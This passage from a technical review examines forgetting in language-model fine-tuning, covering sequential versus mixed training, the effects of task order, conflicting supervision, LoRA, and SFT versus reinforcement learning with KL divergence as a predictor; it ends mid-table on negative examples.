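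Later papers improved the rate for random orders with repetition. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) reached 1/√k, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) reached 1/k^(3/4). Another 2026 paper reached 1/k, which matches the known lower bound. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proved the same rate with a simpler argument that also covers larger learning rates.

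*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) studies greedy orders, which pick each task by its similarity to what came before. In a single pass, a greedy order can cause catastrophic forgetting where a random order does not. The paper cites a bound of 13/√k for random orders, with or without repetition.

Changing the data gradually, with each stage replacing the one before, therefore does not necessarily prevent forgetting. Evron and colleagues note that many research benchmarks use randomly ordered tasks, which may make forgetting look milder than it would on data that changes gradually, as real data often does. However, the limits for large k offer little reassurance to a developer with only three or four fine-tuning stages.

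### Deep networks

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extended the projection account to a class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Standard ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The analysis mainly covers classification with a small penalty on moving away from the previous stage's weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, each stage becomes a projection onto the set of weights that classify every example in the task correctly by a safe margin.

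In a linear model this set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Repeatedly projecting the weights onto each of several convex sets that share a point brings the weights closer to all of the sets. In a deep network the sets need not be convex, so this guarantee does not hold. Schliserman and colleagues give an example with only four weights and two tasks in which forgetting is catastrophic, even though some setting of the weights solves both tasks.

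A local result still holds. If the weights start close enough to a joint solution and the tasks' solution sets are smooth enough there, repeating the tasks in cyclic or random order shrinks the distance to a joint solution by a constant factor each time. Pretraining might put a language model in such a region for some fine-tuning tasks, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

### Stopping before convergence

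Fine-tuning usually stops before the model fits a stage's data perfectly, so each stage removes only part of the error along its inputs. In a linear model, s steps on task A multiply the error by (I − ηΣ_A)ˢ, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and Σ_A is the average of xxᵀ over A's inputs. The error shrinks quickly in directions that are common in A's inputs and slowly in rare ones.

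Chen and colleagues compared s steps on A and then s on B with 2s steps on an equal mixture. For a small learning rate, the sequential multiplier minus the mixed one is approximately

−(η²s/4)(Σ_A − Σ_B)² + (η²s²/2)(Σ_BΣ_A − Σ_AΣ_B).

Swapping A and B leaves the squared term unchanged but reverses the sign of the other term, which depends on the order. The squared term grows in proportion to s and the order term in proportion to s². In a numerical check, the ratio of the order term to the squared term rose from 0.63 after one step to 20.3 after 32. If the two terms push the loss in opposite directions, the order term can be too small to matter in a short run but large enough to outweigh the squared term in a longer one. Training on the same data in the same order could then look better than mixed training at one training length and worse at another.

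Whether A-then-B or B-then-A does better can also change during training, as it did in 216 of 300 random cases in Chen and colleagues' simulations of linear models. The approximation above doesn't fully explain these reversals, because its squared term cancels when one order is subtracted from the other. They must come from higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out. The theory's estimates of when the reversals happen had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the actual times, even in the linear model.

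### Tasks that conflict

The results on repetition assume that some setting of the weights fits every task. Conflicting tasks have no such setting, so repeating them cannot remove the error.

Suppose tasks A and B contain the same input, with target 0 in A and target 1 in B. Training on an equal mix of both leads to a prediction of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on each task. Training on A and then B leads to a prediction of 1, which has an error of 0 on B and 1 on A. The sequential model is more accurate on B, but its average error is 0.5, twice that of the mixed model.

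With unequal amounts of data, mixed training settles on an average weighted by the number of examples. In this one-input case, its squared error on B is

(n_A/(n_A + n_B))² × (target in B − target in A)²,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of examples. Chen and colleagues derive the version for many inputs. The last stage therefore wins on its own task, and by more when the other task has more data. If A has three times as many examples as B, the mixed model's error on B rises to 0.56. Mixed training still has the lowest average error over both tasks in their training proportions.

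For a language model, the equivalent of a compromise between "7" and "seven" would be to give some probability to each, so that it sometimes follows one convention and sometimes the other. The next section describes fine-tuning runs in which Chen and colleagues tested both the finite-budget formula and the conflict formula.

### Predicting the better order

Ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so trying every order is impractical. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) instead derives the best order from the similarities between tasks, using a linear model with hidden factors. Its formula for the average final error uses only the entries above the diagonal of the task-similarity matrix, and rearranging the tasks changes which entries those are. The error therefore depends on where similar tasks fall in the sequence as well as on how similar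 the tasks are overall.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, instead predicts the better order from gradients, without assuming a linear model. Take one small step on A and then one on B. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, where g_A is the gradient of A's loss. This changes B's gradient by about −ηH_B g_A, where H_B (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. Doing the same for the other order and subtracting gives

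θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The expression in brackets is the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two updates. Its dot product with the gradient of the loss on a target family estimates which order leaves the lower loss on that family. A negative result favors training on A first. The calculation needs three gradients and two Hessian-vector products, which takes less compute than training in both orders when each stage is longer than about three steps.

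Sweeney made each prediction at the starting weights and then trained a Llama model with about a billion weights in both orders. The text families came from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers. Over 1,020 trials, the predictions were right this often:

| Training steps on each family | Better order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
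| 50 | 65.3% |

For supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen2.5 model on different kinds of instruction, accuracy at predicting the better order fell from 98.1% at one step to 73.1% at twenty, compared with 50% for random guessing. The obvious explanation is that gradients and curvature change as the weights move, so a prediction made at the start goes out of date. Chen and colleagues suggest that the better order may also vary more from run to run at longer training lengths, which would lower even a perfect predictor's score. Only repeated runs of the same comparison could distinguish these explanations.

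Fifty steps is also short for a fine-tuning stage. Most of the language-model tests trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, 1–2% of the model. When Sweeney trained the corresponding matrices in the last eight layers, accuracy was 80.9%. The method only ranks orders, so it does not show whether the best order would match mixed training.

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested whether the size of the commutator predicts forgetting in small image classifiers. The calculation used a stored summary of task A, rather than its data, and covered the first 20 steps of training on B, about 5% of the stage. When the network had learned A well and was forgetting it slowly, the commutator's rank correlation with eventual forgetting was 0.70 to 0.81 across three datasets. The correlation was 0.33 to 0.58 for the penalty used in Elastic Weight Consolidation, a standard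 method that multiplies each weight's squared movement by its estimated importance to A. When forgetting was fast, the summary soon went out of date, and the Elastic Weight Consolidation penalty predicted forgetting at least as well as the commutator.

The commutator failed on a network that reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks, where the correlation was −0.12. Kwapong traced the failure to A's gradient, which was still almost as large as B's at the end of A's stage, compared with only 4–7% as large in the well-trained networks. The curvature of A's loss matters less while its gradient is large. A short fine-tuning stage that ends while the loss is still falling may be closer to this network than to the well-trained ones.

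### How far the results carry to full fine-tuning

A deep network behaves like a linear model if training barely changes its internal representation of each input. Researchers call this lazy training, and they usually rely on it when applying linear results to large networks. Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning is lazy by measuring the overlap between subspaces of internal activations. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, they found 0.985 for LoRA at rank 8 but only 0.88–0.90 for full fine-tuning. The linear account should therefore describe low-rank LoRA training better than full fine-tuning.

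The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. According to another analysis by Sweeney, which Chen and colleagues cite, these averages add order-dependent noise proportional to the learning rate η. The commutator effect is proportional to η², so the noise can be larger when η is small. With AdamW and 20 steps per family, Sweeney correctly predicted the better order only 57.1% of the time.

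The forgetting bounds also apply only to error on the training examples. Coverage depends on how well the model generalises to new questions, which even a perfect account of the training loss would leave out.

Chen and colleagues used the linear theory to make predictions about real fine-tuning and recorded the results. They were mostly right about whether an effect would exist and which direction it would take, but wrong about where it would change sign as variables such as training length or LoRA rank changed. The paper does not use the theory to estimate the size of any effect.

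## Controlled comparisons of sequential and mixed fine-tuning

In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues reported that language models can lose general knowledge when developers fine-tune them on one task after another. This result does not show whether mixed training would have done better, but several groups compared sequential and mixed training in 2025 and 2026. In their results, sequential training did worse by only a few points when the tasks were closely related branches of maths, but at the other extreme the model lost nearly everything it had learned about the first task.

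### Pairs of maths skills

Chen and colleagues tested their linear theory's predictions in 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They chose base models, which have only been pretrained, because instruction-tuned models have already been through fine-tuning stages that outsiders know little about. The skills were mostly branches of competition maths: algebra, calculus, geometry and combinatorics. For each pair of skills, they trained the five models described earlier (each skill alone, both orders, and the shuffled mixture) and tested them on both skills. Each test had 120 new problems with four sampled answers per problem, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference.

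The main comparison used full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each skill had 622 examples, and the model was trained on them for three epochs. The four skills form six pairs, and each pair was run with three seeds, giving 18 comparisons. In the table, t is the average gain divided by its standard error.

| Accuracy on | Mixed minus sequential (points) | t | Comparisons favouring mixed |
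|---|---|---|---|
| The skill trained first | 4.28 | 8.41 | 17 of 18 |
| The skill trained last | 1.32 | 2.00 | 14 of 18 |
| Both skills, summed | 4.83 | 8.06 | 17 of 18 |

Mixed training outperformed sequential training in all six pairs. Sequential training did not do better even on the skill it taught last, where it should have had an advantage. The gain from mixing, summed over both skills, was 4.83 points (0.0483 in the paper's units), or about 2.4 points per skill. Doubling the data for one skill from 311 to 622 examples raised accuracy on that skill by an average of 4.63 points, roughly twice the per-skill gain from mixing.

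The first two rows add up to 5.60, but the summed row gives 4.83. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their other results account for it. The single-skill rows appear to compare the mixture with only one of the two orders, while the summed row compares it with the average of both. The other order scored 1.54 points higher on average, so including it raises the sequential score by half of that, 0.77, and reduces the mixture's advantage from 5.60 to 4.83. The paper attributes 76% of the total effect to forgetting of the first skill, but that figure is 4.28/5.60, so it describes the gain over only one order.

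The t of 8.06 probably overstates the certainty, because the 18 comparisons reuse four skills and a single model. Counting each pair of skills once leaves six results, which would all point the same way by chance about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues repeated their order comparisons and their conflict experiment from the start, but they do not report repeating this one. They also did not train a sequential model with replay, so the gain may come from revisiting the first skill at all rather than from full shuffling.

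### What a test on the last skill misses

Chen and colleagues originally measured the effect of mixing only on the skill that sequential training teaches last. The absolute gap between mixed and sequential training averaged 1.40 points, less than the standard error of 1.91 points for a single pair, and they say they would have reported no effect on that basis. Most of the damage is in the first skill, which this measure leaves out. Averaging absolute gaps also hid that 14 of the 18 gaps favoured mixing.

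*Sim+Real* (2026) found the same problem in models that predict physical systems such as fluid flows. It compared models trained on simulated data and then on experimental data with models trained on both together. Sequential training had the lowest error on the experimental data in six of eight settings, so a test on that data alone would usually have favoured it. But joint training had 60–87% less error on the simulated data in all eight settings, and it did better in every comparison that gave weight to both kinds of data.

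### Order effects that did not repeat

Three seeds are few for comparing two orders. Chen and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 2.34 points between runs, at which a single pair with three seeds can reliably show only differences of about 5.4 points or more. The gain from mixing was smaller than that, but it was an average over six pairs. The standard deviation they measured was 1.42 points, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to 3.3 points. Sampling only four answers per problem caused 86% of the measured variance, and sampling 16 would lower the smallest detectable difference to 1.9 points. The extra sampling would take minutes, while another training run takes hours.

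More thorough testing does not help when repeating the whole comparison gives a different result. The table below shows the difference in summed accuracy between the two orders of each pair. A positive number means the order shown did better than its reverse. The runs with three passes through the data also used three times the learning rate.

| Order | One pass | Three passes | Repeats of three passes |
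|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, calculus | +7.43 | +0.20 | +0.55 |
| Algebra, geometry | +3.20 | −3.33 | −2.08 |
| Algebra, combinatorics | +7.79 | −6.19 | +0.96, −1.46 |
| Calculus, geometry | −3.96 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Calculus, combinatorics | +1.04 | −1.25 | −0.14 |
| Geometry, combinatorics | +5.06 | +0.91 | −0.83 |

The largest effect after three passes was 6.19 points in favour of teaching combinatorics before algebra, above the 5.4-point threshold. Chen and colleagues repeated this pair twice because it stood out, and got +0.96 and −1.46. One other pair also changed sign on a repeat, and only algebra and geometry showed a gap of more than two points both times. Most pairs have two runs, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much each one varies.

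Training length also changed which order did better. After one pass, algebra before combinatorics led by 7.79 points, and by 6.67 in a repeat, so this effect was stable. But this shorter training left three of the four skills below the untuned model's score, so these runs mostly compare how much each order damages the model. When Chen and colleagues tested checkpoints during the second stage of the longer runs, the lead for the same pair went from +11.2 points to −11.6 before shrinking to within the noise. The better order switched at least once for all four pairs they tracked this way, at the same point in every seed. It also changed during training in most of their linear simulations.

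A fairly modest imbalance in the amount of data changed which order appeared best. The original datasets had 962 algebra examples and 622 calculus examples, and the apparent best order reversed when Chen and colleagues cut every skill to 622 examples.

They had more success with a prediction made in advance. They used the one-pass results to score how well each skill works early in a sequence, then ranked all six orders of algebra, geometry and combinatorics by these scores before training the models. The order they ranked best beat the one they ranked worst by 12.15 points, summed over the three skills. The ranking as a whole was less convincing, because its rank correlation with the results was 0.657, and a random ranking of six orders would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

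Siboni and Rostami (2026) found a more robust order effect in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on two kinds of exercise about neuroscience papers, writing definitions and criticising methods, then tested them on a third kind that was not in the training data, questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. Training on definitions last rather than first raised accuracy by 8.2 to 9.6 points at three model sizes. Accuracy was also 4.7 to 7.8 points higher than when the exercises were shuffled. They had predicted the better order for this pair and for four others. Three of the others showed no clear difference, and in the fourth the predicted order did worse. Each comparison tests only one task that the model did not train on, so the results provide little evidence about coverage.

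*TRACE* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on maths, medical questions and code in all six possible orders, using the paper's own method for limiting forgetting. The average score ranged from 53.0 to 62.3. If repeated runs of the same order had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, six equally good orders would typically produce a range that wide, so the range alone doesn't show that the order mattered.

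### When the two halves of the data disagree

Chen and colleagues ran several versions of their conflict experiment, each with two halves of 864 maths problems. One version used the split between numerals and words described earlier. In another, one half followed a made-up rule that added one to every answer. A control version used numerals in both halves. For each version, they trained on one half and then the other, or on both shuffled together, with eight seeds.

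They then measured how much the model could solve, using the sum of its accuracies under the two conventions. They also measured the share of its correct answers that used the convention it had trained on last.

| The two halves | Total solved, sequential minus mixed (points) | Share using the last convention, sequential minus mixed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals and words | −0.2 | +26.8 |
| Correct answers and answers plus one | +0.5 | +44.3 |
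| Numerals and words, with the convention marked in the prompt | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Numerals in both (control) | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Sequential training made the model favour the last convention far more often than mixed training did, but hardly changed how much it solved. The 95% intervals include differences in total solved of up to about 1.5 points for numerals and words and 3.4 points for the made-up rule. The result was less clear for Arabic and Roman numerals, where the mixed model's total was about five points higher, but that comparison used fewer seeds and their results varied widely.

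Which method looks better therefore depends on how the test treats the two conventions. In the experiment with numerals and words, the sequential model beat the mixed one by 9.9 points when only the last convention counted as correct. When each problem counted under whichever convention the model handled better, the lead shrank to 0.8 points, well within the noise. Unlike the order effects, the 9.9-point lead held up when Chen and colleagues split the pool again in two new ways, with leads of 12.6 and 8.3 points.

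Marking the convention in the prompt removed the conflict, and therefore the shift. The context pattern in McCloskey and Cohen's word-pair experiment, however, did not prevent forgetting. One likely reason is that a pretrained model can already use an instruction about answer format, whereas the 1989 network had to learn what its context pattern meant.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, used the made-up rule to study schedules between full mixing and full separation. Training alternated between the two halves in blocks of 1 to 54 steps. When the learning rate fell to zero, the last convention's share stayed between 41% and 49%, close to the full-shuffling result. Only full separation raised it to 87%. With a constant learning rate, longer blocks shifted the share much more, and it varied by 22 points across eight of the intermediate schedules, instead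 of 4. A falling rate means the last few blocks have little effect, so the final model reflects an average over many blocks.

Siboni and Rostami found a similar effect of the learning rate. The advantage of training on definitions last grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points when they kept the rate constant. Differences in this setting may explain some of the disagreement between studies of data order.

Conflicts like these seem to be rare in public maths data. Chen and colleagues compared 92,359 problems shared by two independently labelled datasets and found only 9 cases of differing conventions. Two datasets that the same group had produced with different methods differed more often, in 1,284 of 65,456 shared problems, but in every case one gave a fraction and the other a decimal, which the scoring software treats as equal. Plain contradictions were more common. One dataset listed 42,535 problems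 twice, and in 3,153 cases the two answers had different values. The conflict results therefore come entirely from data that Chen and colleagues constructed.

### Customer-support tasks

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, compared ways of training one model to do several quite different jobs. They trained more than 200 models at Dialpad, a company that sells business phone and customer-support software, using public datasets and records of the company's own calls.

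The main sequential test on public data used a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, trained on four tasks in the order shown below. In intent classification, the model chooses the customer's purpose from 27 labels, and the score is the percentage of exact matches. The other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Task, in training order | Training examples | Untuned | Sequential, full | Sequential, LoRA | Mixed, full | Mixed, LoRA |
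|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 26,872 | 89.7 | 25.9 | 78.6 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Question answering | 200 | 49.0 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 14,731 | 38.2 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 15,000 | 29.4 | 42.4 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| Average | | 51.6 | 34.4 | 49.1 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

A model trained only on intent classification scored 99.5 with full fine-tuning. After three more stages, its score fell to 25.9, below the untuned model's 89.7. Sequential training had erased the first stage's gain and much of the ability the model had before any fine-tuning. Both sequential models ended with a lower average than the untuned model, although an average of exact matches and word overlap is only a rough guide to coverage.

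A model fully fine-tuned only on question answering scored 39.6 on that task, below the untuned model's 49.0. The task had only 200 training examples, all simulated, whereas experts wrote the test questions and answers. Forgetting explains the further drop from 39.6 to 21.0, but not the gap between 39.6 and 49.0.

Reversing the order shifted the drop in performance from intent classification to chatbot responses. Intent classification, now trained last, scored 98.9 after full fine-tuning. Chatbot responses, now trained first, fell to 27.4, compared with 42.3 for a model trained only on that task. The earlier drop in intent classification therefore didn't happen simply because the task is fragile.

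Sequential training did less harm on Dialpad's own data with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, where it scored lower than mixed training but higher than no fine-tuning. The average score over four tasks was 48.9 before fine-tuning, about 57 after sequential full fine-tuning, 64.6 after sequential LoRA, and just under 70 after either kind of mixed training.

Laskar and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so small differences, such as 42.4 versus 42.1 on chatbot responses, may be due to chance. A loss of more than 70 points is too large for this to matter much.

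### LoRA and full fine-tuning in sequence

LoRA considerably reduced forgetting in both sequences. On the public data, the score for intent classification fell from 97.8 to 78.6 with LoRA and from 99.5 to 25.9 with full fine-tuning. On Dialpad's data, the first task was listing follow-up actions from a call. After the full sequence, its score was 57.8 with LoRA and 46.1 with full fine-tuning, while models trained on that task alone scored 65.0 and 61.3, respectively. When Dialpad's tasks were trained in reverse order, the new first task also scored higher with LoRA, at 53.0 compared with 39.0.

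Some of this protection may come from LoRA learning less of the new task. LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on chatbot responses, both in sequence and when the model trained on that task alone. The study does not compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, so its results don't distinguish better retention from a smaller change to the model. They also don't show that LoRA can replace mixing, which kept intent classification at about 98 with either method.

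LoRA does not always prevent forgetting, either. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) trained small models on general chat data and tested them on school maths. With the same data and method, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights lost up to 16.0 points, while a Falcon-H1 model with 0.5 billion gained up to 10.9. The results also depended on which parts of the network received the added weights, and adding them only to the attention layers protected both models best.

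### Maths, law and code

In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on maths and then on law, and compared each with a model trained on a mixture of the two. Maths accuracy collapsed completely in all three models trained sequentially. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

| Model | After maths | After maths, then law | Mixed |
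|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 42% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 38% | 0% | 40% |

Mixed training generally did little harm to performance on law. On a test of legal holdings, the mixed models scored 86%, 83% and 76%, against 64%, 78% and 76% for the sequential ones. But on a second test, about terms of service, the Llama model scored 27% after mixed training and 86% after sequential training.

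A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model could no longer do any maths. All three models also scored 0% before fine-tuning, when the test gave no worked examples. At least one of them could probably solve some school maths problems at that point, so the test probably also required a style of answer that the models learned in the maths stage and lost in the law stage.

Sequential training had the higher average in one of the study's other comparisons. A Llama 2 model trained on code and then maths scored 4.6% on code and 54% on maths, while the mixed model scored 9% and 40%. Most of the sequential model's lead came from maths, the last task it trained on, and both models were worse at code than the untuned model, which scored 15%. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026), sequential training also beat joint training on mental-health classification tasks,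 where interference between tasks hurt the jointly trained model.

### Why the losses differ so much

With sequential training, Chen and colleagues' models lost about 4 points on the first skill, and Laskar and colleagues' model lost more than 70. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in how closely the tasks were related, whether they shared an answer format, and how long training continued after the first task.

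A model that trains on calculus after algebra still practises much of what algebra needs, including working through a problem and presenting a single final answer. Summarising conversations, however, gives a model almost no practice at choosing among 27 intent labels. Chen and colleagues describe the internal representations of their four maths skills as nearly identical. Their measure uses only the best-aligned direction, so it is weak evidence for that claim, but the skills clearly have a lot in common.

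Answer format could account for a large part of the collapse in customer support. Each public task required a structured answer with its own fields: an intent label, an answer with evidence, a summary, or a decision about using a tool. Under exact matching, a model that answers in the wrong format gets no credit, even if it has understood the customer. Chen and colleagues' maths problems all required the same kind of answer, so models could not lose credit this way in their main comparison.

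Tests of single-task models support this explanation. Laskar and colleagues trained one model only to name the outcome of a call, and it scored below 5 on every task that required written text. Models trained on action lists and on meeting summaries, which both require written text, scored 57.1 and 48.3 on each other's tasks. A weighted average of the call-outcome model's parameters and the original model's, with one-fifth of the weight on the call-outcome model, scored 46.7 on action lists, up from 3.6, and still scored 77.8 on call outcomes. Siboni and Rostami noticed a simpler format problem. After training on definitions and critiques, which both have long answers, most of their models wrote too much on a fill-in-the-blank task whose answers averaged 1.4 words.

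The experiments also differed greatly in how long training continued after the first task. In the maths experiment, the second stage lasted 117 training steps, or three passes through 622 examples. In the customer-support sequence, 29,931 examples followed intent classification. If each stage made five passes through its data, as the mixed training did, the model processed about 150,000 examples after the first task, about 80 times as many as in the maths experiment. This gave the weights much more opportunity to move away from values that worked for intent classification.

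These studies do not vary relatedness, format and stage length one at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues did try a less closely related pair, algebra and physics, and found almost no difference between sequential and mixed training. But they scored only the subject trained last, a measure that had also hidden the forgetting between maths skills, so the result does not show how much algebra the model lost.

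## Experiments on what causes the loss and whether it can be recovered

A model whose maths score fell to zero after training on law may have lost the skill or only the answer format, and the studies of fine-tuning sequences could not determine which. Other experiments keep the new task fixed and change only how the model learns it, and a few test whether the old ability can be recovered. Most comparisons of training methods use a single new task and then test the model's general abilities, so they measure how much of its original ability the model loses, rather than forgetting across several fine-tuning stages.

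### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with RL, using the same prompts. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following, pronoun resolution and coding.

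Both methods raise the probability π(y|x) that the model gives answer y to prompt x. They minimise

SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], where y is a supplied answer,

RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], where y is an answer that the model has just generated.

E is an average over prompts and answers, and A is the advantage, which is positive for answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. The RL runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and usually computes A by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong,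 every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights.

Learning rate and batch size affect both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best retention that RL and SFT achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. As accuracy on the new task rose, benchmark scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The SFT answers for maths and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the two methods also differed in the answers they learned from.

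Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing* (2026). For SFT, they used correct answers written by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the two larger models' gain on the new task and average loss on the other tasks, in points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
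|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, RL improved more than twice as much as SFT, so learning less can't explain its better retention there. RL learned less than SFT on instruction following, so that comparison is less clear.

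### KL divergence as a predictor

To find out what determines how much a network forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built a test small enough to run about 500 times per method. They trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of clothing and 500 handwritten digits. For the digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer a picture of a 4 with 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

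Forgetting followed a single curve for both SFT and RL when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), the divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs from the new task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved and 52–55% for changes in the network's internal activations. In the language models, the quadratic fit explained 71%. Developers could track this divergence during training because measuring it requires no data from old tasks.

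The parity task also shows why two models with perfect accuracy can differ in KL. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The nearest distribution that is always right drops the odd digits and gives each even one 0.2. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.9) = 0.11. SFT with every even picture labelled "0" pushes the network towards a distribution that is also always right but has a divergence of log(1/0.18) = 1.71. (These figures use KL(π‖π₀), because the other direction is infinite when π rules out an answer that π₀ allowed.)

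With language models, the arbitrary part of the label is usually the wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a linear classification model that SFT can cause forgetting even if every training answer is correct, because fitting the answers' style also shifts the boundary between correct and incorrect answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the KL explanation directly by training the digit network with SFT on labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest in KL divergence to the original network's. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RL. They ran this test only on the digit network, so the result does not show that specially chosen answers would make SFT better than RL for a language model.

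They also proved that RL favours nearby solutions under certain conditions. If a model samples answers and keeps only the right ones, the kept answers follow the distribution closest to the model's current one among all distributions that give only right answers. Training on them moves the model towards that distribution, and repeating the procedure leads to the policy closest to the starting model that is always right. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular geometry, which is not generally true of neural networks.

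Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variance in forgetting. This may be partly because they pooled tasks on which KL has very different scales. After SFT on its own answers to a general-knowledge task, a small Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. After RL on arithmetic puzzles, the same model had a KL of 34.9 but lost 0.9 points. KL may therefore be useful for comparing runs on one task, but a single KL threshold for safe training is unlikely to work across tasks.

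### How recent the model's own answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to on-policy data. They illustrate this with simulated bell curves that represent old and new behaviour. When the model was a single curve that had to move from old to new, the equivalent of SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour, slightly less than the 0.70 lost by the equivalent of RL. When the model had one curve for each behaviour, SFT lost more than RL. SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap because it moved probability from the old curve to cover the new target, while RL moved the second curve and left the old one almost intact. As the target moved further away, RL also began to cause forgetting.

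*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. If the SFT data contains only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour zero probability. The corresponding result for RL assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, which makes retention much easier.

To see how recent the answers must be, Chen, Razin and colleagues compared three sources of SFT data:

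- Answers from the 70-billion-weight model caused severe forgetting.
- Correct answers that the model itself had written before training also caused severe forgetting.
- Correct answers that the model wrote afresh at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none, and accuracy on the new task was as high as with the larger model's answers, or higher.

The experiments with the third version covered two Qwen models and two tasks. If the result holds for other models and tasks, developers could get much of the benefit of RL without generating new answers at every step.

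Training a model on correct answers sampled from its original version can still cause large losses, which is a problem for the simplest version of the KL explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that these answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. In the digit network, labels from that distribution gave the best retention. But a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with RL.

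A likely reason is that this model had at most five sampled answers per question and overfit to them instead of matching the distribution they came from. Its KL after training was 39.3, compared with 4.1 with RL. Choosing nearby answers therefore isn't enough if training still changes the model a lot.

### The dispute over negative examples

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but explained it differently. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to negative examples, because RL lowers the probability of wrong answers and SFT never does. According to Chen, Razin and colleagues, Lai and colleagues attribute it to a particular way of computing the advantage.

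Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of negative examples on the chemistry task by comparing four methods:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |
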